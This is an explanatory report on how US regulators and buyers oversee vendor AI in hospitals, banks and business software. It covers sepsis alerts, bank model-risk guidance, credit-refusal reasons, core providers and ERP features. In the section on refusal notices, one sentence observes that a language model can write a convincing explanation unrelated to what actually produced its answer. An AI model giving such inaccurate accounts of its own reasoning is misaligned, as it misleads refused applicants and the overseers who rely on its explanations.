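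The harm from such a delay depends on the tool. A year's wait for Epic's first version, which at Michigan had an AUC of 0.47 before treatment began, would have done patients little harm. Review would probably have exposed the problem, since the FDA's summary for the ImmunoScore separates patients scored before the onset of sepsis from those scored after. But the same wait would have delayed the much better 2022 version, leaving hospitals with the old score. Reviewing each locally retrained model would take even longer, and retraining may be part of why the new version works.

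Those who want less FDA review also rely on professional judgement. Congress wrote this idea into the review condition, which treats the doctor as the safeguard if the doctor can check the software's reasoning. A doctor who ignores an obvious error can be sued. The study of drafted replies makes this argument less convincing. Liability also puts pressure mainly on the doctor, because a patient can identify the doctor more easily than the company that wrote the prompt. It may make doctors more careful without giving the vendor much reason to improve the model.

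Michael Craige argues in The Regulatory Review that much of the AI entering hospitals is outside the FDA's remit, including decision support that meets the four conditions, models that hospitals build themselves, and generative assistants. ONC's source-attribute requirement covered predictive tools supplied with certified EHRs whether or not the FDA regulated them. When ONC decided in October to end it, the agency relied partly on the FDA to keep algorithms safe, although the FDA had announced nearly ten months earlier that it would leave more of those algorithms outside its oversight.

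Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA considered a cardiovascular risk score built into an EHR to be a device. Since January the agency has not intended to regulate it, and from December 28 the vendor will no longer have to disclose its source attributes. The FDA's guidance still treats a sepsis alert as a device, so oversight of the alert depends on whether the agency enforces that interpretation.

The FDA's review condition could give hospitals some of the information they are losing. The agency recommends that vendors meet it by describing the intended patients, the inputs, the data behind the model and the results of validation studies, a list that overlaps considerably with the source attributes. A hospital can ask its vendor in writing whether the vendor considers each feature a device and, if not, how the feature meets each of the four conditions. If the vendor answers that doctors can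 review the basis for a feature's recommendations themselves, the hospital can ask to see the descriptions that would let them do so.

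## How US banks are expected to test vendor models

No US agency reviews a vendor's credit score or fraud model before banks buy it, though the FDA can review a sepsis alert before hospitals buy it. Each bank has to test the model itself, and government examiners judge how well the bank has tested it. Banks call this work model risk management, which means listing the models they rely on, testing them, challenging the results and monitoring the models after launch.

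Three federal agencies issue the guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks. State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011, was the main federal text for 15 years. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 (OCC Bulletin 2026-13), which keeps the same basic steps.

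### Testing a credit score without seeing its code

Suppose a bank with $5 billion in assets makes personal loans through its core banking platform. The platform's vendor adds a score that estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 8%.

The bank first enters the score in its model inventory. Under the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011), the inventory should cover models in use, in development and recently retired. A useful entry gives the model's version, its purpose, the loans it affects and the employee responsible for it. Someone also has to check the inventory against each platform update, because updates may add features.

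Reviewers then assess conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design makes sense for the bank's purpose. If the bank built the model, they can read the code and question the developers. RiskSpan, a firm that tests models for banks, writes in *Validating Vendor Models* that reviewers of a vendor's model often lack the code, access to the developer, adequate documents, the development data, and a clear view of what the custom settings do.

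A bank that buys a credit-risk score can ask the vendor which borrowers and years the training data cover, how the vendor defined default, and how the score performed in tests. If the data come from years when few people defaulted, the score may underestimate risk. The bank's reviewers can also run made-up applications through the model, changing one input at a time. If an applicant's estimated risk falls when their debts rise, the bank can ask the vendor to explain why.

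The third step, outcomes analysis, compares the model's estimates with what happened. One form is back-testing, which uses data from a period the developer did not use to build the model. The bank runs the score on 4,000 loans it made two years ago, using only what it knew about each borrower at the time.

| Risk band | Loans | Estimated default rate | Estimated defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
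| Low | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 26 |
| Medium | 1,400 | 3% | 42 | 60 |
| High | 600 | 10% | 60 | 85 |
| Total | 4,000 | 3.1% | 122 | 171 |

The score ranks borrowers well, since the actual default rate rises from 1.3% in the low band to 14.2% in the high one. But there were 40% more defaults than estimated. If the estimates were right and each borrower's default were independent of the others, the total would usually fall between 101 and 143. Defaults tend to rise together in a downturn, so reviewers should check whether the local economy got worse before concluding that the model is at fault.

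A score that leads a bank to refuse good applicants can still look fine in a back-test, because the bank never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. A hospital testing a sepsis score, by contrast, learns what happened to the patients the score did not flag.

Benchmarking, which means comparing the model with a second one, helps a little with this. The bank can score the same applications, including those it refused, with another vendor's product or a simple formula based on debt, income and late payments. If the simple formula ranks borrowers just as well, the vendor's score adds little. If the two disagree sharply about an applicant, staff can read the file. Agreement is weaker evidence that a score is right, because both models may rely on the same flawed credit records.

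The bank cannot repair the vendor's model, but it can apply its own adjustment to the output, called an overlay. Here it could multiply every estimate by 1.4. An applicant with a vendor estimate of 6% would then have an adjusted estimate of 8.4%, and the bank would refuse the loan. The bank needs to record why it added the overlay and review it whenever the vendor updates the model. Otherwise it may correct an error that the vendor has already fixed.

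The bank monitors the model by repeating these checks after launch. Loans can take years to go bad, so the bank also needs earlier signs of trouble, such as a jump in refusals or in missed early payments. After each update, it can rerun the 4,000 old applications and see whose estimates have changed.

Each of these steps depends on what SR 11-7 calls effective challenge, which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get changes made. These people need competence, influence and the right incentives. The full text, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), warns that a model's users are less likely to challenge results that favour them. A loan officer paid by volume, for example, has little reason to complain that a score is too generous. The challenger should be someone whose pay does not depend on the loans and who has the authority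 to limit or stop the use of the score, since only the vendor can change the model.

Small banks have the same statistical problem as small hospitals. A bank that makes 200 such loans a year would expect about six defaults, and chance alone could produce anything from two to 11. The 2011 text allowed smaller banks to rely on vendors' models without employing their own developers, but they still had to make sure each model suited their business.

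### What changed in April 2026

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into estimates by applying statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | The method must also be complex. Mathematical theories, simple arithmetic and fixed rules no longer count |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
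| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Who validates | Generally staff who did not build the model and do not use it | Reviewers independent enough to be objective |
| Vendor models | The same principles as for in-house models | The same principles, even if the vendor withholds code or data |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |
| Banks that do not follow it | Agencies wrote that all banks "should ensure" their policies were consistent with it | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

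The vendor's credit score still counts as a model under the new definition. A fixed rule that blocks every transfer over $5,000 to a new payee does not, even if it appears on the same screen as a trained fraud model. Fixed rules are easier to read and check, which is a reason to exempt them, but a simple tool can still need checking, as Practice Fusion's pain alert did.

Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), how much work a model needs depends partly on its materiality, which combines its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects, with its purpose. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it and monitor its performance.

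The $30 billion figure excludes most banks from the guidance's main audience. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion, though the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter applied to every bank it supervised. The new guidance can still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. The new threshold spares small banks paperwork designed for large ones, and the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 they did not have to validate models every year. But smaller banks are also the most likely to depend on a vendor for their models and the least likely to employ someone who can test them.

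The section on vendors keeps the main duty, which is to validate the product. The agencies describe this validation as important, whether the bank or an outside firm does it, even though they accept that the bank may not receive "the underlying code, data, or methodology". Sound practice includes understanding the model's design and development data, comparing its output with outcomes, and documenting any customisation. None of this obliges the vendor to supply evidence, so the bank has to negotiate for it. The agencies' separate guidance on outside suppliers, which they proposed to revise in September, covers contracts with vendors.

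The agencies also gave banks more freedom over who does the testing. They now say the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. That is sensible for a bank with two analysts, but examiners will find it harder to object when a team at a large bank reviews its own work.

The new text states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor model risk management. SR 11-7 was also guidance, not regulation, but banks treated it as nearly binding. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, notes that GAO, Congress's audit office, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Orrick reports complaints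 that examiners applied SR 11-7 more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks.

### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

Another footnote in SR 26-2 describes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". For tools the guidance doesn't cover, the footnote says each bank's own way of managing risk "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls". It also says the principles apply to other kinds of AI, which would include a fraud score learned from past transactions.

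This changes less than it seems to for a feature that drafts letters to customers. The 2011 definition covered only methods that produce quantitative estimates, so it did not clearly cover drafting tools either. The agencies asked banks at the time to keep a "rigorous control process" for approaches outside the definition, which is somewhat firmer than the new wording.

The exclusion matters more when a bank uses a generative or agentic tool for the kind of decision it used to base on a score. If the bank in the example replaced its credit score with a language model that reads each application, the guidance would no longer cover the decision, although the applicants and the possible losses would be the same.

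Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, had told the White House science office that a lack of regulatory clarity was one barrier to adopting AI, and had asked for the agencies' expectations to cover AI from outside providers. The exclusion instead gives banks more freedom without making those expectations much clearer. The American Bankers Association still welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation.

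The case for flexible testing is strongest when banks use AI to defend against fraud and hacking. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) argues that refusing to use a model also carries risks. Criminals can use new AI tools at once, while a bank may wait months to complete a validation process designed for loan-loss models. The article calls full testing before launch nearly impossible when vendors keep updating a model and staff keep finding new uses for it. Even so, it concludes that banks remain responsible for the risks.

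No single test can show how a changing tool will behave, but a bank can rerun a fixed set of cases after every update, as a hospital can with chart summaries. SR 26-2 already lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank pays closer attention to the model's limits. The agencies could have extended that allowance to generative tools instead of excluding them altogether.

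Critics mainly complain that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this objection, though it accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, a validator and performance limits. When several agents work in a chain, each acts on the previous one's output, so a bank may struggle to say who is responsible for an error that started three steps earlier.

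### What the agencies have said since

In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the April guidance, the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic tools. On July 9, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request for information as planned, and there were no news reports of its publication by early December. Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC (2021) had already asked about banks' use of AI and about suitable governance and controls.

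Examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape reports that the state regulators' umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers in September.

On November 4 the OCC gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic tools, which it calls "Super Intelligence", a term that a recent executive order uses in place of artificial intelligence. The framework has 16 components, including permitted use, human review, vendor risk, testing and audit (OCC, 2026). It advises examiners to consider what a tool can do and how much harm a failure could cause, rather than how sophisticated the tool is. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.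 This sorts tools better than the April definition, which leaves out tools that follow fixed rules, however much money they move.

The framework covers much of what an auditor would want to know about a vendor's agent. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists some of the records a bank may keep: who can start the agent, which data and systems it can reach, what it may do, and when staff should suspend it. For riskier uses, the bank may also test how it would detect a failure, contain it and carry on without the agent.

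The OCC states that the framework sets no expectations for banks. It guides only the OCC's own examiners and does not specify an error rate or a minimum test. The critics' complaint is weaker than it was in April, because examiners at national banks now have a list of things to ask about, but a bank still cannot look up how much testing is enough.

### When an examiner can require a fix

Examiners who find a serious weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank must correct. On August 27 the OCC and the FDIC raised the threshold for these findings in a joint rule that took effect on November 2. According to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026), a practice is now unsafe or unsound only if it departs from accepted standards of prudence and has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of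 loss to the federal deposit insurance fund. For a matter requiring attention, examiners need only a reasonable expectation of such harm, or an actual violation of law. Examiners can mention lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore.

In the example, the vendor's score missed 49 defaults. If the bank lost $8,000 on each, it would lose about $390,000 in total, which is less than 1% of annual profit for a bank that earns $50 million a year. An examiner who found the error could probably issue only an observation. The same 40% error could well be material in a score used for most of a bank's lending. The rule also lets the agencies set a lower threshold for institutions that present more risk.

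The April guidance kept the agencies' power to act on unsafe or unsound practices, but four months later two of the three agencies narrowed the meaning of that phrase. The Federal Reserve has adopted a similar focus on material financial risk but has not issued a rule. PwC thinks the change lets banks concentrate on their most serious problems but warns that with fewer formal findings, boards may notice new problems later. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap such limits, arguing that they could hinder the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

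The rule measures harm by its effect on the bank's finances. A fraud model that wrongly freezes thousands of customers' payments might cost the bank very little, so examiners would need to find a violation of law before they could demand a correction.

### Reasons for refusing credit

One such law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives refused applicants a right to an explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision on a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or that the applicant's score was too low.

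The legal duty falls on the bank, even when the vendor keeps the model's workings secret. If the bank cannot find out why a score was high, it cannot lawfully use that score to refuse people.

Vendors often return reason codes with each score. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose them. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or among all applicants, and then name the factors with the biggest shortfalls. This is simple for a scorecard that adds up points. In a machine-learned model, the effect of one factor can depend on the others, so the vendor has to estimate each factor's contribution. Two reasonable estimation methods may give different reasons for the same refusal.

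A bank can check the reason codes without access to the vendor's source code. Suppose an applicant's estimated risk is 11%, above the bank's 8% limit, and the vendor's software gives too many recent credit applications as the reason for refusal. A reviewer resubmits the form with no recent applications, and the estimate falls only to 10.6%. The reviewer then restores them and lowers the applicant's debt payments from 45% of income to 30%. The estimate falls to 7%, so the notice should have named debt. Repeating this for 100 refusals would show roughly how often the codes are misleading.

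Overlays need a separate check. When the bank's adjustment raises an estimate from 6% to 8.4%, the vendor's software may still treat the applicant as accepted and produce no reasons, so the bank has to work them out itself. A language model, by contrast, can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with what produced its answer. The exclusion in SR 26-2 does not excuse the bank. Morrison Foerster notes that under the OCC's framework, AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged, even if it makes outcomes harder to explain.

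The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, applied the duty to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that they could not excuse missing or vague reasons by saying their technology was too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that checking the closest box on a sample form is not enough if that box does not give the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a bank should check that each circular is still in force before citing it. The duty applies either way, because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

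Examiners also keep more power over refusal notices than over a score that loses the bank a little money. In August the OCC proposed to limit formal findings of legal violations to "substantive" ones, which would include patterns of violations that affect customers. If a vendor's score led the bank to give hundreds of applicants the wrong reason for refusing them, that would probably count as substantive, even if the bank lost no money.

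## How US supervisors oversee the companies that run banks' core systems

A bank that finds its vendor's credit score too low can adjust the score itself, but only the vendor can repair the model. Most US banks buy their core banking platform from one of three companies. Federal supervisors can examine those companies directly, and in September 2026 they said they would give the companies more attention. The supervisors also proposed looser guidance for the banks that buy from them.

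### Three companies and their AI partners

Fiserv, FIS and Jack Henry were the three largest core providers in 2022. Together they served more than 70% of US depository institutions (banks and credit unions), and the largest alone served 42%, according to a survey cited in the OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025). The country had about 9,500 such institutions at the time, so the largest provider served roughly 4,000 of them. If it released a faulty fraud model to all of them, they would all have the same fault at once.

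Fiserv now works with OpenAI, FIS with Anthropic, and Jack Henry with Google. This puts two companies between the bank and the model. The bank usually has a contract only with the core provider, which decides what to tell the bank about the AI developer.

If an AI agent on a core platform investigated fraud alerts and could freeze an account, the facts a bank would need to audit it would be scattered across different places.

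| Fact | Who knows it | How the bank could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model version is running | The AI developer and the core provider | A contract term requiring notice of changes |
| Which instructions and account data the model receives | The core provider | Documentation, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement |
| How often the agent is wrong at other banks | The core provider, if it measures this | Only if the provider or the other banks share it |
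| Which accounts the agent froze, and why | The core provider's logs | A contract term giving the bank those logs |
| Whether each freeze was right | The bank | Its own case files |

EHR vendors have had to give hospitals a standard list of facts about their models, but no federal rule requires core providers to do the same for banks. Banks may also be unable to ask each other. Some told the OCC that non-disclosure agreements get in the way of sharing information about providers' prices, services and contract terms. The federal rule against gag clauses covers only health IT.

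### The Bank Service Company Act

Supervisors' power over core providers comes from the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank hires another company for services the Act covers, the bank's federal regulator may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The Act covers posting deposits, calculating interest, preparing statements, and other bookkeeping, accounting, statistical or similar functions. The regulator does not need a complaint or a suspicion of wrongdoing to examine the work. The bank must notify the regulator of the arrangement within 30 days.

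The Act plainly covers posting transactions, and a fraud score probably counts as a statistical function. Whether it covers the AI developer is less clear. The Act applies to services a bank obtains "by contract or otherwise", so a regulator could argue that it covers subcontractors. The developer could answer that its customer is the core provider, not the bank.

The agencies cannot examine every supplier. *Risk-Based Supervision*, a page of their IT examination handbook archived in 2013, describes how they select technology providers for joint examination. Core processors come first on its list, ahead of payment switches and internet banking companies.

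The examiners' report goes to the provider, and banks that were its customers at the time of the examination can get part of it. Banks still choosing a provider cannot get it, although they have the most use for it. Customers may not publish what they receive or pass it to another bank. The OCC has asked whether it should share parts of these reports with more of the banks it supervises, according to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025).

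Secrecy gives providers more reason to be candid with examiners. Without it, a provider could expect its weaknesses to reach 4,000 customers, and through them its rivals and perhaps hackers. This is a strong argument for keeping an unpatched security flaw secret, but a much weaker one for a fraud model's error rate, which the agencies could publish without helping an attacker very much.

Supervisors can also order a provider to change its practices. In 2011 four agencies took action against Lender Processing Services, which prepared foreclosure documents for banks, after examiners found that staff had signed affidavits without knowing whether the facts in them were true. A consent order required the company to correct its practices and hire an independent consultant to review past documents. An order about a faulty model could likewise require a fix and an independent review of past refusals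 or frozen payments.

The limits of this power are debatable. The OCC interprets it to cover providers' billing, which it calls an inherent part of performing a service. If the power covers billing, it surely covers errors in a fraud model. But Covington expects debate about the OCC's authority if the agency pursues other ideas in its request, such as certifying that a provider's contract terms are fair.

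The Act gives no such power to the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions. Congress granted the NCUA similar authority in 1998, when regulators feared that computers would fail at the turn of the century, and let it expire at the end of 2001. Since then the NCUA has been able to examine a vendor only with the vendor's cooperation. It has repeatedly asked Congress to restore the power. Credit union trade groups have opposed this because of the cost, and because the banking agencies already examine many of the same vendors. The second objection is fair for Fiserv or Jack Henry, but it does not apply to a vendor that serves only credit unions.

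### The contract, from due diligence to exit

Examinations are periodic, and a bank sees little of what examiners find. Day to day, its power over a feature depends on its contract. June 2023 guidance from the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC divides a supplier relationship into five stages: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. The first step in the Federal Reserve's *Third-Party Risk Management*, a companion guide for community banks, is to identify the relationships that support higher-risk activities. Signs of such activities include access to sensitive data, transaction processing and supply of essential technology, all of which apply to a core provider.

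**Due diligence** is the bank's investigation before it signs. The bank may be unable to do this for an embedded feature, because it chose the platform years before the feature existed. Before turning the feature on, it can still ask for test results and the model's purpose, and run the feature on old transactions if the provider allows it.

**Audit rights** let the bank or someone acting for it check the provider's work. A provider with 4,000 customers will not let each of them send a team, so banks usually accept an outside auditor's report on the provider's controls. Such a report can show that only authorised staff may change the fraud model, but not how much fraud the model catches. To measure that, the bank needs the right to store every score and submit its own test cases.

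A bank needs notice of model changes so that it knows when to test again. A good notice clause would allow urgent updates at once, with same-day notice and a way to return to the previous version. Requiring 30 days' notice of a new version, with the right to keep the old one meanwhile, would at times be a mistake for fraud models, because criminals who find a gap will use it for all 30 days.

**Data return** matters during the contract as well as at its end. Banks complained to the OCC about limits and fees on getting their own data, including getting it in a format that modern systems can read. A contract that defines the bank's data as accounts and transactions may leave out the scores, reason codes and agent logs. After moving to a new provider, the bank could be unable to show why it refused a loan two years earlier.

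**Deconversion fees** are what the old provider charges to hand over the data and close the service. Suppose a poor fraud model costs a bank $50,000 a year more than a rival's would, and leaving costs $600,000 in fees. The bank would need 12 years to recover the fees, not counting staff time, so it will stay, and the provider knows this. PYMNTS's *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (2026) names these fees and opaque pricing among the reasons an exit strategy may exist only on paper.

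Some contract terms are less one-sided than they look. Some banks told the OCC that a rival provider may pay part of the termination fee to win their business, and that longer contracts can bring lower prices.

### What community banks told the OCC

The OCC took up these complaints in stages. In May 2025 it asked about community banks' move to digital services, and many of the 22 replies were about core providers. It then spoke informally to some banks, and on November 28 it published a request for information about the providers. Comments closed on January 27, 2026.

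Besides fees, data access and secrecy, the banks complained about systems written in old programming languages that connect poorly with other companies' products, limits on using outside suppliers, unwanted services sold in bundles, and bills so confusing that staff spent many hours finding repeated errors. Banks that have trouble checking a provider's bills would likely also struggle to check its fraud model.

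The request also cites an American Bankers Association poll in which institutions gave their core providers 3.19 out of 5 for overall satisfaction and 2.78 for effectiveness. The OCC calls this a high level of dissatisfaction. To me it looks closer to indifference, since 3 is the middle of the scale and several banks described good relationships with providers that took requests and made it easy to connect other products. The OCC does not say how many banks it spoke to, so its list shows what kinds of complaint exist but not how common they are.

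The banks' main worry about AI was delay. Almost all doubted that their providers could supply what they needed in time, and they stressed AI and digital currency in particular. The OCC asked how banks verify that a provider's new products work, but it mostly heard demands for more features sooner, which gives providers little reason to spend longer testing them.

The Independent Community Bankers of America asked for shared due diligence, better access to supervisory information about providers, and more consistent oversight. It said these changes would cut duplicated work and help small banks negotiate (Independent Banker, *ICBA shares feedback on core providers with OCC*). The American Bankers Association recommended steps that the providers themselves should take to increase competition and transparency (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA offers recommendations for improving third-party supervision*,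 2026).

The OCC had also raised the idea of a public, searchable database of banks' experiences with providers, including complaints. This could expose bad billing quickly, because every bank sees its own bill. It would reveal less about AI, because a bank that has never measured its fraud model's error rate cannot report it.

### The 2023 guidance and the proposed replacement

On September 11, 2026, the three banking agencies and the NCUA proposed to replace the 2023 guidance. Like the text it would replace, the proposal is guidance and does not bind banks or their suppliers. Some of the press called it a rule, including the summary of the American Banker article *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026), although the article's headline correctly calls it guidance.

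The comparison below draws mainly on Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

| | 2023 guidance | September 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | A life cycle, with lists of factors to consider in contracts and monitoring | Four components: identify risks, oversee them in proportion, decide which to accept, and govern the process. No such lists |
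| Where to look hardest | "Critical activities", judged by risk if the supplier fails, effect on customers, or effect on finances | "Higher-risk" relationships, where disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or material financial harm |
| Inventory of suppliers | All of them | An inventory "may be useful"; banks may leave out low-risk suppliers |
| The bank's own risk assessment | No special deference | Examiners consider the bank's "reasonable judgment" |
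| Joint work with other banks | Less emphasis | Banks may use consortia, standard-setting bodies and outside assessors |
| Credit unions | Not covered | Covered |

Dropping the critical activities category matters less for the core platform than for the AI inside it. A bank cannot operate without the platform, so its relationship with the provider will be higher-risk under any definition. But if the provider's fraud model wrongly froze 3,000 customers' payments in a month, the effect on customers would be enough to make the activity critical under the 2023 text. Under the proposal, the bank would ask whether the problem could break the law or materially harm its finances, and it may well not. The word "disrupted" also describes an outage better than a model that keeps running but is often wrong.

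The looser supplier inventory is a smaller loss because even a complete list of suppliers does not change when an existing supplier adds an AI feature. The bank would have to catch that change in its model inventory, but the April guidance on models, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic tools.

Losing the lists of contract factors could hurt small banks more than large ones. The 2023 text named the right to audit, notice of significant changes, use of subcontractors, and return of data at termination. A community bank with no specialist lawyer could use the lists as a checklist and tell a provider that regulators expected these terms. The agencies object that examiners and banks treated the lists as boxes to tick, even for suppliers that posed little risk. Even if that is true, the agencies could have kept the lists for core providers alone.

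The proposal keeps banks responsible for what suppliers do on their behalf in regulated activities. Under the proposal, departing from the guidance is not by itself grounds for supervisory action. The agencies extended the comment deadline from November 16 to December 16, and the Federal Reserve also moved the deadline for a separate community bank guide to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The agencies will rescind the 2023 guidance only when they finish the new one, so a bank negotiating this month can still use the old lists.

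### The joint statement on core providers

On the day of the proposal, the agencies also issued a statement on the providers. OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists it as "Risk-Based Supervision of Certain Services Provided by Core Providers to Community Banking Organizations". The agencies did not have to wait for comments on the statement, as they did with the proposal.

Under risk-based supervision, examiners focus on the services where a provider's failure would hurt community banks most, and providers face more scrutiny. Campbell reports that the regulators said these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their due diligence. PYMNTS reads the two documents together as a recognition that dependence on a provider is itself a risk when the bank cannot negotiate.

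The statement does not create a new legal power, and the agencies did not need one, since the 1962 Act already lets them examine the services. But it could change whom examiners question. When a bank with $300 million in assets cannot explain a fraud score because its provider will not answer, an examiner can criticize the bank, which can do nothing about it, or question the provider on behalf of every customer. Questioning the provider is plainly better, though outsiders would find the results hard to judge because the examination reports are confidential.

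### The FDIC's plan to certify suppliers

The FDIC wants some checks on suppliers to happen before banks sign contracts with them. In August 2026 it was in early talks with trade groups about a body to certify technology companies that pass voluntary checks, according to Lucy (2026), in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*. The trade groups represent banks and financial technology companies, and the body would probably be called the Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization (BISDO), according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Travis Hill, now the FDIC's chair, suggested something similar in 2023 as a board member.

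Under the plan described in Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus*, BISDO would write or adopt standards that match supervisors' expectations for managing suppliers. Independent assessors would test each company or product against those standards, and any that passed would receive a certificate and be listed in a registry. Many banks could then rely on the same assessment. Taking part would be voluntary, and a certificate would not mean that a regulator had endorsed the company or product.

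The plan seems to fit young technology companies better than core providers. A start-up with no track record gains a lot from a certificate that helps persuade banks to consider it. Fiserv already has its customers, and they can't easily leave, so it might not seek a certificate. The FDIC could ask large providers to take part, or banks could demand a certificate at renewal, but small banks have had little success with such demands.

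### Could one shared test replace thousands of reviews?

If 4,000 institutions each spent 40 hours a year reviewing the same provider's fraud model, they would spend 160,000 hours in total, much of it sending the provider similar questions and filing identical answers. A thorough shared test might take 4,000 hours, or one hour per institution. Little independence would be lost, because reviews based on the same vendor documents are barely independent of each other.

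Shared testing would also measure things a small bank cannot. If a bank suffers 20 frauds a year and the model catches 60% of them on average, the share caught in any one year could range from 40% to 80% by chance. Pooling data from 500 such banks would give 10,000 frauds, enough to narrow that range to 59% to 61%.

But a pooled average can be wrong for each bank in it, just as two hospitals using the same sepsis score can get very different shares of correct alerts. If the model caught 60% of frauds and wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest payments everywhere, one flag in nine would be right at a bank with 100 frauds per 100,000 payments. At a bank with 10 frauds per 100,000, one in 84 would be right, and staff would soon stop reading the flags. Each bank therefore still has to choose its own threshold, count its own false alarms and check any adjustments it has made. If that took each bank ten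 hours, the total for all 4,000 institutions, including the shared test, would be 44,000 hours, about a quarter of the original.

The test's coverage matters more than the hours it saves. Standards built around supplier management tend to deal with security, finances, backup plans and procedures for changing software. A provider could meet these standards with a fraud model that misses half of all fraud. To replace the banks' reviews of a model, the assessors would have to run it on pooled transactions and publish error rates by type of bank. They would also have to repeat the test after each update, or the certificate would soon describe a version no longer in use.

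If the provider chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor has a reason to be lenient, and a mistake would affect every bank that relied on the certificate. Banks could instead pay through a consortium, which the September proposal would allow. If 4,000 institutions each paid $500 a year, they would raise $2 million annually, probably enough to test one provider's main models properly.

Banks would also need to know that examiners accept the result. Banks remain responsible for their suppliers, so a cautious bank may collect the certificate and still send its 40-hour questionnaire. The agencies could prevent much of this duplication by saying in the final guidance which parts of a review a shared test can replace.

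## Auditing AI in accounting, payroll and hiring software

When a vendor hosts companies' accounts, an independent auditor examines the vendor's controls and writes a report, called a SOC 1, that the auditors of all its customers can use. Accountants designed this arrangement for software that follows fixed rules. Vendors now add features that predict an account code or draft an entry, and even an accurate SOC 1 report may not show how often those features are wrong.

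### What the vendors have built in

The table gives one example from each of four large vendors.

| Vendor and feature | What it does | Who completes the step |
|---|---|---|
| SAP Cash Application | Matches incoming payments to customers' unpaid invoices | The software, if its confidence in the match is above a level the customer sets; otherwise staff |
| Oracle Fusion Payables | Reads supplier invoices and predicts which account to charge when there is no purchase order | Staff, under the customer's approval rules |
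| Microsoft Business Central Payables Agent | Turns emailed invoices into draft entries | A person, who reviews and posts the draft |
| Workday Candidate Skills Match | Rates how well a job application fits the job posting | The employer's recruiters, according to Workday |

SAP sells Cash Application separately, so it is not strictly an embedded feature, but it clears entries in the same ledger. Its confidence figure, like a sepsis score, may be poorly calibrated, so a company should check a sample of automatic matches before choosing the confidence level for automatic matching.

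Oracle updates its Fusion software every quarter, and its release notes show which features arrive switched on and which a customer must turn on. A finance team can read that list before each update and decide who will test what. Workday told a court that its customers can turn Candidate Skills Match on or off.

An ERP system's ordinary audit trail records which user made an entry, when, and what changed. For an AI feature, an auditor also needs the model version, the input and the original suggestion, and should ask the vendor where it stores each of these and for how long. An administrator can often withdraw an agent's permission to post entries but still let it draft them, which is less drastic than turning it off for the whole institution.

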